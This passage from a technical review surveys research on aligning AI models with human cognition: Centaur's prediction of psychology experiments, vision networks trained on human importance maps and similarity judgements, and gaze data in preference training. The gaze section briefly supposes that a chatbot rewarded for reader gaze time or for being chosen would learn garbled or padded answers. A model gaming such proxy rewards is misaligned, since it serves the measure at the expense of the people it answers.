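The same study raises doubts about how much Centaur's size contributes. Oh and Gobet retrained a 70-billion-parameter Centaur for comparison and scored it on new participants in 38 of the Psych-101 tasks. A model with 0.6 billion parameters matched it, as long as its adapters were at least 32 numbers wide instead of 8. Fine-tuning improved eight models' scores by an average of 0.188, whereas going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters within one family improved the score by only 0.019.

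Model size mattered much more on 18 experiments that were not in Psych-101. The eight models' scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, compared with 0.509 to 0.537 on the familiar tasks, and the largest model in each family did best. All 14 fine-tuned models in the study beat the best model without fine-tuning on the familiar tasks, but only three did on the new experiments.

A close fit to new participants is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do in a new experiment. The small models seem to have learned most of what can be learned about how people behave in these tasks, while a large model has general knowledge from its original training on text. Performance on new experiments is the more important measure for a general model of the mind, and the choice data seem to contribute less to that performance.

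### Response times and brain activity

Binz and colleagues also tested whether Centaur resembles people in ways it was not trained to. According to Hick's law, people take longer to respond when they are less certain what to choose. The researchers measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the possible responses and used this to predict nearly 4 million response times. The analysis accounted for 87% of the variation in response times with Centaur, 77% with the psychologists' models and 75% with Llama. These percentages include variation that the analysis attributes to groups within the data, such as generally slow or fast participants, so the differences between the percentages are more informative than the percentages themselves.

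Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, reply that this measure of uncertainty is just a summary of Centaur's choice probabilities, which its training had pushed towards human ones. Any model that predicted choices equally well would predict response times about as well, however it arrived at its predictions. The result supports Hick's law and the accuracy of Centaur's probabilities, but is little independent evidence about how Centaur reaches its predictions.

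The brain data have a similar weakness. In one analysis, Binz and colleagues used each model's internal activations to predict brain activity in 94 people performing the two-step task, fitting a separate regression for each person and brain region. Centaur's activations gave better predictions than Llama's. In a second analysis, of five people reading sentences, Centaur's advantage averaged only 0.007 in correlation (p = 0.045).

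Orr and colleagues argue that the regressions mostly pick up information that anything performing the task would have to contain, such as which option is about to be chosen. One result from the two-step task supports them: Centaur's predictions were best for the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, the hand participants used to press the keys. Binz and colleagues themselves suggest that Centaur's skill at predicting choices may explain this result.

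Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that a high correlation with brain activity is easy to obtain. They gave general language models an example of activity in 14 brain regions and asked them to produce similar numbers for each decision. But they measured whether the pattern across regions resembled the human pattern, and a model could do well on that by repeating the example every time. Binz and colleagues measured whether predicted activity within a region rose and fell with real activity from trial to trial. Repeating the example would fail that test, so the argument from Orr and colleagues is the better reason for caution.

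### Whether other models fit as well

Da Pelo and colleagues also tested whether models without Centaur's training could predict choices in the two-step task. They gave five general language models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a document about the task's reward structure to consult. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58. On the magic-carpet version, Centaur had scored 0.51, the psychologists' model 0.61 and Llama 0.63. Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that a fit close to Centaur's does not require fine-tuning on human choices, and so can't be a sign of specially human-like mechanisms.

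The comparison is less reliable than it looks. It covers 300 decisions, while Centaur's score comes from 9,702. The researchers could not read the general models' probabilities, so they estimated them by asking for each decision 150 times. Most importantly, the document included information about rewards on the current trial, which a player learns only after choosing. When the researchers removed this information, Llama 4 Maverick's score worsened from 0.54 to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's from 0.55 to 0.688, close to the 0.693 expected from guessing. Nearly all of the models' success depended on information that people did not have when they chose. Centaur's fit to this task may be harder to reproduce than Da Pelo and colleagues suggest.

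In a conceptual argument that does not depend on this experiment, they list mechanisms that psychologists think people use in the two-step task and check whether Centaur has them. These include adjusting estimates a little after each reward, working out where each first choice is likely to lead, and holding only a few items in memory. Centaur's parameters do not change during a session, its design has no separate step for calculating where a choice leads, and its memory for the session is far larger than a person's. Centaur satisfies only one item on the list, which is keeping earlier information available.

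This is a reasonable description of how Centaur is built, but it doesn't establish what the network has learned to do. A network with fixed parameters can still update an estimate within its calculations as it reads through a session, just as a calculator can keep a running total without being rewired. Finding out whether Centaur does this would require examining those calculations, which Binz and colleagues propose as future work.

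### Predicting the same person in a different task

Psychologists often want to know whether traits such as caution carry over from one situation to another. They can't test this with Psych-101 because it does not link participants across experiments. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected and published linked data, with 261,551 decisions by 591 people on 12 tasks. Most people were assigned six tasks. The tasks involve learning from rewards, trading off risks or delays, recognising patterns, and dividing money or cooperating with others.

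They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on Psych-101 and then on the new data, so that it learned to predict a person's choices in one task from that person's choices in another. They then ran a shuffled control, replacing the person's earlier behaviour with somebody else's:

| Type of task to predict | Own earlier behaviour | Another person's | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from rewards | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.810 |
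| Risks and delays | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.889 |
| Patterns | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.804 |
| Social decisions | 1.065 | 1.119 | 1.125 |

Even another person's behaviour helped the model a little, perhaps because it shows how people in general respond. But using the wrong person's behaviour removed 90% of the benefit for social decisions, 69% for decisions about risks and delays, and 25% for patterns. The model was evidently using information about the individual, at least where preferences matter more than skill.

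The effect is small. For choices about risks and delays, giving the model a person's own behaviour made that person's actual choices about 7% more probable than giving it someone else's. When Asano and colleagues left a task out of training, the extra training improved predictions for that task in nine of 12 cases and worsened them in three. They also found that the model's simulated players varied less than real people in how well they learned from rewards. Cross-Centaur adds evidence that some traits carry over between tasks and that a model can detect them, but it doesn't identify what those traits are.

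### Using a predictor to find what a theory misses

Oh and Gobet propose a more modest role for models like Centaur, in a method called scientific regret minimisation. Human choices are partly random, so even a perfect theory would not predict them all. When a simple theory predicts 70% of choices, a psychologist can't tell whether the rest are noise or the theory has missed something. If a network predicts 80% from the same information, the theory has missed something, and the psychologist can look for it in the choices that only the network gets right.

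Researchers have already used networks built for single tasks to find what theories of human behaviour miss. Oh and Gobet describe a network trained on about 13,000 problems about risky choices, which captured patterns that all 21 existing theories had missed. Another, trained on 82.8 million moves in a board game, exposed systematic failures in a theory of how people plan ahead. Such networks need a lot of data for each task. Binz and colleagues argue that Centaur lets researchers use this method for small experiments too, and they tried it on one with fewer than 100 participants.

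In that experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts had rated them positively. The experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. Binz and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe people's strategy. In its description, people choose the product with more positive ratings and follow the best expert if there is a tie. They turned this strategy into a formula and compared it with Centaur using the Akaike information criterion, which measures how well a model predicts the data and penalises adjustable parameters. The formula scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5, where lower is better.

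They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted much better than the formula. In these cases people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. In one of them, the experts' ratings were:

| Expert | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate | 1 | 0 |
| 80% accurate | 0 | 1 |
| 70% accurate | 0 | 1 |
| 60% accurate | 1 | 1 |

Product B has three positive ratings and A has two, so counting favours B, but the participant chose A. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the strict rule with a blend:

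value = σ × (score that favours the best experts) + (1 − σ) × (number of positive ratings)

The first score gives the four experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so product A gets 1.125 and B gets 0.875. The blend favours A when σ is above 0.8 and B when it is below. With σ adjusted for each participant, the new formula scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and people can read it.

This procedure does not require Centaur to think like a person, only to predict well from information the participants also had. The experiments with altered prompts matter because if Centaur had relied on some quirk of the transcripts, the choices it got right would have led the researchers to that quirk. Orr and colleagues ask what anyone would have learned if Centaur had predicted badly, since the fault could lie in the training data, the method or any of 70 billion parameters. The procedure avoids this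 problem because it tests the short formula, whose failures led directly to a specific change.

The example also shows how much work remains for the psychologist. Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine simple rules instead of adding up weighted ratings, a strategy the original study had also considered. But their blend is a weighted sum too. With σ at 0.9, it gives the four experts weights of 1, 0.55, 0.325 and about 0.21. It beat a version of the weighted strategy with fixed weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so the result may only mean that people favour the best experts more strongly than those weights allow. The researchers also revised the formula after looking at some of the choices they scored it on, so it needs a test on new participants.

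Choices alone can't show whether people combine two rules or weigh every rating, because the same formula describes both. Other human data might, but Orr and colleagues complain that the comparisons with Centaur left out richer records of behaviour, such as eye tracking and people's spoken accounts of their thinking. In this experiment, eye tracking could show whether someone looked at all eight ratings before choosing or stopped after the best expert's.

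## Training image recognition on what people see as important

For several years, image-recognition networks that named objects more accurately also tended to be better models of human and monkey vision. This is no longer true of the most accurate networks. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) examines how well networks predict the activity of neurons in the monkey inferotemporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. The fit improved with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, until accuracy reached about 70%, when the best networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. More accurate networks fit the neurons less well. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperforms people on ImageNet, fits them no better than a network from 2019.

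Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) found a similar trade-off in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*. They compared 84 networks with human feature-importance maps, which mark the parts of an image that people consider important for recognising what it shows. DenseNet121 matched the maps best, reaching 38% of the agreement between people. ConvNext, the most accurate network at 85.8%, reached only 22%, the same as a network with 63% accuracy.

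Linsley and colleagues suggest that the most accurate networks have learned to use cues that matter little to people, such as background textures and watermarks. These cues can raise accuracy when photographs of the same kind of object share them. Fel and colleagues therefore tried training networks to rely on the parts of an image that people choose as important.

### Measuring accuracy, neural fit and importance

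ImageNet accuracy is the share of test photographs for which a network's first choice among 1,000 categories matches the label. This can be unfair when a photograph shows several objects but has only one label, so Linsley and colleagues also used a version that accepts several labels. About 30% of their networks scored within the human range on this version, and the fit to neurons still declined among the more accurate networks.

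Measuring the fit to neurons takes several steps:

1. Researchers show images to a monkey while electrodes record its neurons, and give the same images to the network.
2. A linear regression learns to predict each neuron's response from the activity in one layer of the network.
3. The regression then predicts the responses to images left out of the previous step, and the researchers correlate these predictions with the recordings.
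4. They divide the correlation by the highest one possible, given that a neuron does not respond identically each time the monkey sees the same image. A correlation of 0.4 with a ceiling of 0.8 gives a score of 0.5.
5. They repeat this for every layer and keep the best score.

The importance maps come mainly from an online game called ClickMe. A player marks the parts of a photograph that seem most useful for recognising the object. Those parts appear on a blank canvas, and a neural network tries to name the object from them as quickly as possible. The more often players mark a pixel, the higher its value in the map. ClickMe has produced maps for 196,499 ImageNet photographs. Unlike gaze recordings, these maps show what people deliberately chose as important. A smaller game, Clicktionary, in which a second person guesses instead of a network, provides more reliable maps for 200 photographs.

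For the network's own map, Fel and colleagues calculated how much a slight change in each pixel would change the network's output:

Mⱼ = ∂f / ∂xⱼ

Here f is the network's score for a category and xⱼ is the value of pixel j. For each photograph, they computed the rank correlation between the human map and the network's map. They then divided the average by 0.66, the correlation between maps made by two halves of the players. DenseNet121's 38% therefore corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.25.

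Even a perfect correlation would not show how a network uses the regions it relies on, for example whether it uses the shape of an elephant's ear or the texture of its skin. Fel and colleagues distinguish *where* the important features are from *how* an observer uses them.

The network's map also measures only the effect of small changes. If a network already gives "elephant" a probability close to 100%, changing the ear slightly may hardly affect its output, even though removing the ear would change its answer. A network can also raise its score by highlighting the areas people usually select, whatever the photograph shows. The average of all the ClickMe maps is brightest near the middle, and using it for every photograph matched individual human maps at least as well as half of the 84 networks did.

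### The neural harmonizer

Fel and colleagues call their training method the neural harmonizer. For each training photograph with a ClickMe map, it works as follows:

1. The network classifies the photograph, and the method computes the map M of its sensitivity to each pixel.
2. It makes several progressively blurred and shrunken copies of M and of the human map H, so that the maps can agree on the general area even where they differ in detail.
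3. It rescales every copy to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and sets values below the mean to zero.
4. It measures the remaining difference between the two maps at each size and adds this to the ordinary classification error.

The full loss is

loss = λ₁ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(M))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(H))⁺‖ + classification error + λ₂ Σ θ²

where Pᵢ is the copy at size i, z is the rescaling, and the plus sign means keeping only the positive values. The last term discourages large parameters θ, which is a common way to limit overfitting.

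The rescaling matters because the two maps have different units. Suppose a human map has the values 0, 0, 0 and 4 in four regions, and the network's sensitivities are 10, 10, 10 and 50. After step 3, both become 0, 0, 0 and 1.73, and the penalty is zero. The network only has to be relatively more sensitive to the fourth region. The loss contains no map penalty for photographs without a human map.

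Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way. For a vision transformer (ViT), the match with the ClickMe maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and ImageNet accuracy rose by 4%. Two older networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, improved in similar ways. EfficientNetB0 also matched the maps much better, but its accuracy barely changed.

The loss directly rewarded matching the human maps, so the gain in accuracy is a more interesting result than the better match. Fel and colleagues also trained VGG16 and ResNet50 with the same settings but without the maps. Both reached only their published accuracy, so the settings do not explain the improvement in those two models. This check did not cover the ViT. A control with shuffled maps would be stricter, because random maps had helped question-answering models as much as human maps did.

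Fel and colleagues also tested the networks on a task that involved no map penalty. They asked 199 people to decide within 550 milliseconds whether a picture showed an animal. Each picture revealed between 1% and 100% of the most important pixels according to Clicktionary, against visual noise. The researchers compared how quickly the accuracy of people and networks rose as more pixels became visible. The harmonised ViT followed the human curve more closely than the ordinary one, which needed to see more of the object to decide accurately.

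This test comes closer to measuring how a network uses features. But it first revealed the pixels that human importance maps ranked highest, so a network trained to rely on such regions should need fewer pixels. Revealing pixels in a different order would show whether the network resembles people in more than the regions it relies on.

### Neurons and altered images

Stronger evidence comes from recordings of neurons, which the harmonizer does not use. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, tested six harmonised networks and 135 others on recordings from two monkeys. Each monkey saw 14 photographs, shown repeatedly in different positions to map which parts of a photograph made each neuron respond. The recordings covered 95 neurons in three sets. In every set, the harmonised networks predicted the responses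 significantly better than the best of the other 135.

As in the earlier odds example, this result is stronger evidence than a better match with the ClickMe maps, because the loss did not reward a fit to neurons. Harmonising also improved the fit without a new network design, which suggests that the most accurate networks fit neurons poorly partly because of how they are trained.

However, a fairly simple explanation does not require a shared process. The electrodes were in areas that respond strongly to faces, and ClickMe players tend to mark the faces of animals. A network that learned to rely less on backgrounds and more on faces would probably predict these neurons better, regardless of how it processed the faces. An analysis of two versions of ResNet-50 fits this explanation. The harmonised version's predictions depended mostly on parts of faces, heads and arms, while the ordinary version's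 depended more on backgrounds and edges.

Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of neurons could have biased the results, but note that these neurons also respond to objects other than faces and that the harmonizer's maps mark many kinds of objects. Testing neurons with no preference for faces would be more convincing. A good fit would still show only that a layer of the network contains information similar to what the neurons carry, because the regression selects and reweights the layer's activity to match them. Even the harmonised networks explained only 50–60% of the variation in neural activity.

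Small changes to a photograph can make a network misclassify it, for example by labelling a panda as a gibbon. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) searched for the smallest such change to each of 1,000 photographs. More accurate networks generally needed larger changes (a correlation of 0.70), but these changes fell less on the parts of the object that people consider important (a correlation of −0.53).

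Harmonised networks did better in both respects. The changes that fooled them might distort a monkey's face and leave the rest of the photograph alone. It took an average change of 14.69 to fool a harmonised ResNet50, compared with 23.95 for a version trained specifically to resist such changes, but the harmonised version was 14% more accurate on ordinary photographs. Linsley and colleagues argue that people are more likely to notice changes to important features and to be affected by them too, which would make such changes less useful to an attacker.

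The location of the changes is not independent evidence, though, because the researchers scored it against ClickMe maps, the same kind of data they had used in training. The search for a successful alteration also follows the network's sensitivity to each pixel, which is what the harmonizer trains. The size of the change needed is better evidence of a wider benefit, because the loss did not reward it. Testing whether the altered images mislead people as they do the networks would require showing them to people.

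### Training on judgements of similarity

While importance maps concern parts of one image, other researchers train networks on how people compare whole objects. In an odd-one-out task, someone who sees a dog, a fish and a chair will probably choose the chair, although the dog and the fish look very different. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that making ImageNet networks larger improved their accuracy but did not consistently bring them closer to human similarity judgements.

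*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) argues that standard networks represent fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, better than broad ones. In one ordinary ViT, pictures of lizards lay close to pictures of some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. The researchers developed AligNet to correct this. It uses the THINGS collection, which contains millions of odd-one-out choices but covers only 1,854 pictures of objects.

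AligNet first turns a large existing network into a "teacher". That network represents each picture as a list of numbers x, and AligNet learns a transformation Wx + b that makes the similarities between pictures more like those people perceive. The similarity of pictures i and j is

Sᵢⱼ = (Wxᵢ + b) · (Wxⱼ + b)

and the probability that they are the most similar pair among i, j and k is

p = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / (exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ))

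If the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Training brings these probabilities closer to estimates of how often people would choose each pair, so the teacher also learns where people are uncertain. This training raised the teacher's agreement with human choices from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and the researchers put the highest achievable agreement at 66.7%.

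The teacher then produces far more data than people could. It sorts about 1.3 million ImageNet pictures into clusters, and the method draws 10 million sets of three pictures, two from one cluster and one from another. Other networks, called students, learn to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for these sets. A penalty on changes to a student's parameters helps it retain what it had already learned.

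Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the students on judgements from 473 people, which they had not used in training. The table shows how often one student, a smaller model related to the teacher, chose the same picture as the majority of people. The third column gives the figures for the same student trained by a teacher that had not learned from human choices.

| Pictures to compare | Original student | Ordinary teacher | Human-trained teacher | One person with the majority |
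|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three from different categories | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% | 61.9% |
| Three from the same category | 53.4% | 57.4% | 60.9% | 65.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 82.0% | 90.8% | 93.8% | 89.2% |

In two rows, the student agreed with the majority more often than individual people did. This is possible because individuals have personal opinions and make slips, whereas the student learned what people usually choose.

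The students also became more uncertain about the comparisons that took people longer. The researchers measured a student's uncertainty by how evenly it spread its probability over the three possible pairs. For pictures from different categories, the correlation between this uncertainty and people's response times was at most 0.18 in the original networks and rose to between about 0.4 and 0.5. This result is more informative than agreement on choices alone because response times were not a training target. But people tend to respond more slowly where they disagree, and the teacher had trained on estimates of that disagreement. A student could therefore predict slow responses without any process like human deliberation.

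### Which gains came from the human judgements

AligNet also improved image classification. Muttenthaler and colleagues gave networks a single labelled example of each category and asked them to classify new pictures. Scores rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. The networks also did better when the training and test pictures showed different types within a category, for example when they learned "dog" from Dalmatians and then had to recognise poodles. On natural photographs that networks often misclassify, accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points on average.

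However, networks in the same family as the teacher got slightly worse at recognising blurred or noisy photographs and artistic versions of objects, such as sketches and sculptures. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger network, gained almost nothing on the tests with unusual or degraded photographs, and sometimes lost accuracy.

A student may improve simply because it learns from a strong teacher, so the version with an ordinary teacher is an important control. The ordinary teacher produced most of the benefit when networks had only one example per category. The human-trained teacher did better than the ordinary one in 80 of 110 combinations of network and dataset, a statistically significant but small difference. The choice of pictures to compare mattered more, because drawing them at random instead of from clusters made the results substantially worse.

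Human judgements did more to raise agreement with people, but how much depended on the student model. In the table's first row, the score rose by 21.6 points, 16.8 of which came from the human-trained teacher. An ordinary ViT trained only on ImageNet gained 31.6 points on the same test, but 20.1 of those came with the ordinary teacher, because that ViT still had much to learn from any network with broader training.

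When Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned two students directly on the human choices in THINGS, without a teacher, the students' accuracy with one example per category almost always fell below its original level. Even after training on those choices, they agreed with them less often than AligNet students did. The researchers blame overfitting, which is easy with only 1,854 pictures. Using a teacher avoids much of this problem by applying the pattern in people's choices to over a million other pictures.

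The gains also grew with the size of the network. With ten examples per category, AligNet raised average accuracy by 2.4 points for a ViT with 22 million parameters, 6.3 for one with 87 million and 8.3 for one with 305 million. But it could not replace ordinary training. A network that learned from AligNet alone scored about 27% on ImageNet with one example per category, compared with 56% for a network of the same size that had ordinary training first.

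### Predicting how people learn new categories

If human-trained networks represent objects more as people do, they should also help predict what people do with those objects in a new task. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) tested this with two games. In one, 91 people gave each of 120 pictured objects to one of two dinosaurs and learned from feedback which dinosaur liked what. The hidden rule might be that one dinosaur liked metallic objects. In the other, 82 people repeatedly chose between two pictures to earn points. No picture appeared twice, so memorising the answers did not help.

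To simulate a learner, the researchers took a network's internal representation of each picture and trained a simple linear model on the pictures a participant had seen so far. They then examined how well the model's prediction for the next picture predicted the participant's choice:

R² = 1 − (negative log-likelihood of the choices under the model / the same under random guessing)

A score of 0 means predicting choices no better than guessing, and 1 would mean predicting every choice with certainty. The best of 86 networks were versions of CLIP, which were trained on captioned pictures rather than human similarity judgements.

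Demircan and colleagues compared three sets of networks trained on human data (harmonised, DreamSim and gLocal) with their ordinary versions. DreamSim networks had trained on people's judgements of how alike pictures were, and gLocal, a forerunner of AligNet, had transformed existing networks using THINGS. None of the methods consistently improved predictions of people's choices, and DreamSim made them worse. On average, the harmonised and gLocal networks did become better at the games themselves.

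The result for gLocal is the most surprising because gLocal should have had an advantage. The hidden rules came from properties that other researchers had derived from the THINGS choices, so gLocal had trained on closely related data. One possible reason for the mixed results is that people make mistakes while learning, and a representation that makes the rule easier to find does not necessarily lead to the same mistakes. The study did not include AligNet, which might do better, but its agreement with people on similarity would not be enough to show that.

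The study also found that a network can be more human by one measure and less human by another. Networks that matched the THINGS choices more closely tended to predict learners better (a correlation of 0.54), but those that matched the ClickMe maps more closely tended to predict them worse (−0.48). Demircan and colleagues suggest that agreement about individual pixels may conflict with agreement about meaning. Scale may also explain the negative correlation, without any direct conflict between the two measures. Larger networks and those trained on more pictures predicted learners better, and Fel and colleagues had found that modern, accurate networks tend to match ClickMe maps less well.

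### Other tasks that gain or lose

The benefits of training on similarity judgements depend on the task and on how the training changes the network. In its review of earlier work, *Beginning with You* (2025) describes a study by Sundaram and colleagues in which such training improved counting, finding the same object in other photographs, and dividing an image into its parts. Performance on most other tests stayed about the same. The review also reports that fine-tuning CLIP on data about how people perceive objects made it match both human judgements and neural responses better, another case of transfer to neural data, this time without importance maps. But *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) notes that simply transforming a network to fit human similarity judgements can harm its other abilities. gLocal avoids this by preserving which pictures are close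 neighbours in the network's representation.

Overall human likeness only weakly predicts how well a network resists deliberately altered images. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared 118 existing networks on 106 tests and attacked each with four methods. A network's average fit to neural data explained at most 13% of the differences in resistance to the attacks. Its average match with human behaviour explained about 7%, and only for the weakest attacks. Under stronger attacks, scores on many of the individual behavioural tests correlated negatively with resistance.

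Some individual tests were much better predictors, particularly those that measure whether a network recognises objects by shape or by texture. Training a network for a specific human habit, such as relying on shape, might therefore make it more resistant than training it for human likeness in general. Hoak and colleagues did not test this, because they compared finished networks and did not train any to use shape.

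Training networks to match people's broad similarity judgements might also make the networks easier to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) measures networks' agreement with people on visual strategies, on fine similarities such as those between two species of butterfly, and on broad ones such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass. Agreement on the broad similarities was generally low, but it correlated strongly with how well people could interpret a network. AligNet improves this kind of agreement most. Comparing how well people interpret the same network before and after AligNet training would test whether it also makes networks easier to understand.

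## Using eye movements and preferences to teach models human judgement

Training on importance maps and similarity judgements can bring a network closer to the way people see objects. Chatbot developers want their models to learn what people consider a good answer, which is harder to record. They usually train the models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Some researchers now add eye movements, hoping that gaze contains information about people's judgements that their choices leave out.

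### Behaviour, judgement and values

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take, and it gives him two answers. He spends a long time reading a garbled sentence in the first answer, then picks the second because it is longer and looks thorough. That evening he reads the packet, finds that the second answer gave the wrong dose, and decides that the first was better. His gaze and his choice are behaviour, his later opinion is a judgement on reflection, and getting well safely is what he valued throughout.

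A model would learn to write garbled sentences if it were rewarded for how long the reader looks at its text, and long answers if it were rewarded when the reader chooses its answer.

In *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), real readers also spent more time per word on rejected chatbot answers than on preferred ones. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 24 people reading pairs of answers to questions drawn from a pool of 360. The effect was small. An effect of that size would make the rejected answer slower to read, per word, in about 58% of pairs. Word length does not explain the result, because the preferred answers contained longer words, which normally slow readers down. But the preferred answers also contained more words, and people may skim long answers. The preference labels came from the people who had originally rated the answers, so the study compares one group's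 gaze with another group's preferences.

With pictures, people tend to look longer at the one they prefer. In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026), 30 people made 1,800 choices between two AI-generated images. They looked at the image they chose for an average of 2.30 seconds and at the other for 2.13 seconds. Gaze is limited evidence of thought in any task, and whether longer gaze goes with approval or disapproval depends on what people are looking at.

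### How preference training works

Many developers begin by training a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r. It predicts the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

p = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Scores of 2 and 0 give a probability of 88%, and scores of 0.5 and 0.3 give 55%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

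Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. It trains the chatbot on the pairs themselves, with the loss

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B))])

A is the preferred answer, π is the probability that the chatbot gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability that a copy frozen before training gives it. The function σ converts any number into a probability, and β controls how strongly the loss reacts to small changes. If β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the term inside σ is log 4 and the result is 80%. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among the models whose developers used DPO.

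Both methods need only the choice. A person who guessed and a person who was certain provide the same training example.

### Reward models that receive predicted gaze

In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2025) gave a reward model synthetic gaze data as an extra input. Two existing networks, trained on recordings of people reading ordinary texts, generated the data by predicting measures such as the total time a reader would spend on each word.

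The researchers used 6,567 training pairs from one collection of answers and 5,938 from another, and built reward models from three language models. They measured how often a reward model gave the higher score to the answer people preferred. On the first collection, accuracy was about 66% without gaze and 70–72% with the best way of adding it. On the second, it was 53–55% without gaze and 59–62% with it.

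Reporting the best of several versions makes the method look better than it is. The second test also had only 364 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.6 points. However, all 30 combinations of language model, collection and method beat the version without gaze. The comparisons are not independent, because they share test questions and baselines, but luck probably does not explain the whole gain.

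The networks that predicted gaze received only the text that the reward model already had, so the reward model cannot have learned from them how anyone reacted to these particular answers. The networks may have contributed general knowledge about which words readers find difficult or important, which is hard to learn from a few thousand pairs. But word length and frequency might have helped just as much, and using them in place of predicted gaze would show how much of the gain depends on human reading.

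Predicted gaze is also an imperfect substitute for recordings. For the answers in the OASST-ETC study, one of the same two networks predicted a smaller difference in total reading time between preferred and rejected answers than the eye tracker recorded. On answers where all three readers agreed, it predicted no significant difference.

Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, took the next step and used predicted gaze to train chatbots. One of their methods used a gaze-based reward model. The other kept an ordinary reward model, which gives a whole answer a single score R, and divided that score among the words:

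rᵢ = R × exp(tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(tⱼ)

where tᵢ is the predicted reading time of word i. The words that hold a reader's gaze longest get the most credit for a good answer and the most blame for a bad one, so the method does not treat long gaze as approval.

Both methods needed only 54–68% of the usual number of training steps, but the finished chatbots were about as good as those trained without gaze. The speed-up may not require human data, because the predicted reading times were far higher for nouns and verbs than for words such as "to", and a simple list of word types could make the same distinction. Galliamov and colleagues also cite earlier work that sped up training by dividing the score according to the reward model's own attention.

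### Recorded gaze and grammatical errors

Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025), in *AlEYEgnment*, used recorded gaze for a task in which long looks are a sign of trouble. Their data came from 38 people reading sentences from 153 pairs, each made up of a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. Readers tend to slow down and look back when they meet an error. The researchers used DPO to train a language model with 7 billion parameters to prefer the grammatical sentence, and added a second term to the loss:

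α × (similarity of the model's representations of the two sentences) × (difference in readers' gaze)

α sets the strength of the term. The penalty is largest when the model represents two sentences alike although people read them very differently. Bondar and colleagues tested whether the model could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and averaged the accuracy of the trained versions over three runs:

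| Training | Sentences like those in training | Other kinds of sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 72.9% |
| DPO | 72.6% | 67.2% |
| DPO with the similarity penalty but no gaze | 76.2% | 73.7% |
| DPO with the similarity penalty and gaze | 80.2% | 79.3% |

Adding gaze to the similarity penalty raised accuracy by 3.9 and 5.6 points, about half of the total gain over plain DPO. The rest came from the penalty itself, which requires no human data.

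The remaining gain may not come entirely from the readers' gaze data. Multiplying the penalty by gaze differences changes its average strength as well as which pairs it affects most. A shuffled control, in which each pair gets another pair's gaze difference, would separate the two effects. The term also uses only the size of the difference and not which sentence people found harder, so the model had to get that from the grammatical labels.

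Bondar and colleagues also added synthetic gaze for another 30 pairs, which made almost no difference. *Improving Vision-LLMs with Human Cognitive Signals* is a short proposal by Lopez Cardona, Abadal and Arapakis to compare recorded and synthetic gaze more directly. They would track people's eyes during preference annotation and use the data alongside DPO.

### Gaze as a sign of confidence

The OASST-ETC study and the image study trained no preference model, so neither can show whether gaze data would improve one. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that people's gaze began to shift towards the image they would pick about a second before they pressed a key to choose it. The location of the last fixation predicted the choice 76% of the time, and the other gaze measures together did so 68% of the time. Since people were about to reveal their choice anyway, the researchers say that training on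 gaze without asking for choices may be premature.

Gaze also contained some information about confidence. People switched between the two images 0.38 times per second when they had low confidence and 0.31 times when they had high confidence. The number of switches in a trial distinguished high-confidence choices from the rest with 66% accuracy, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always giving the more common answer. Developers could use this information to give uncertain choices less weight in training. But they could also ask people how sure they are, as this study did with a single key press, so gaze would be worth recording only if it improved on their answers.

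### When a more accurate reward model gives worse results

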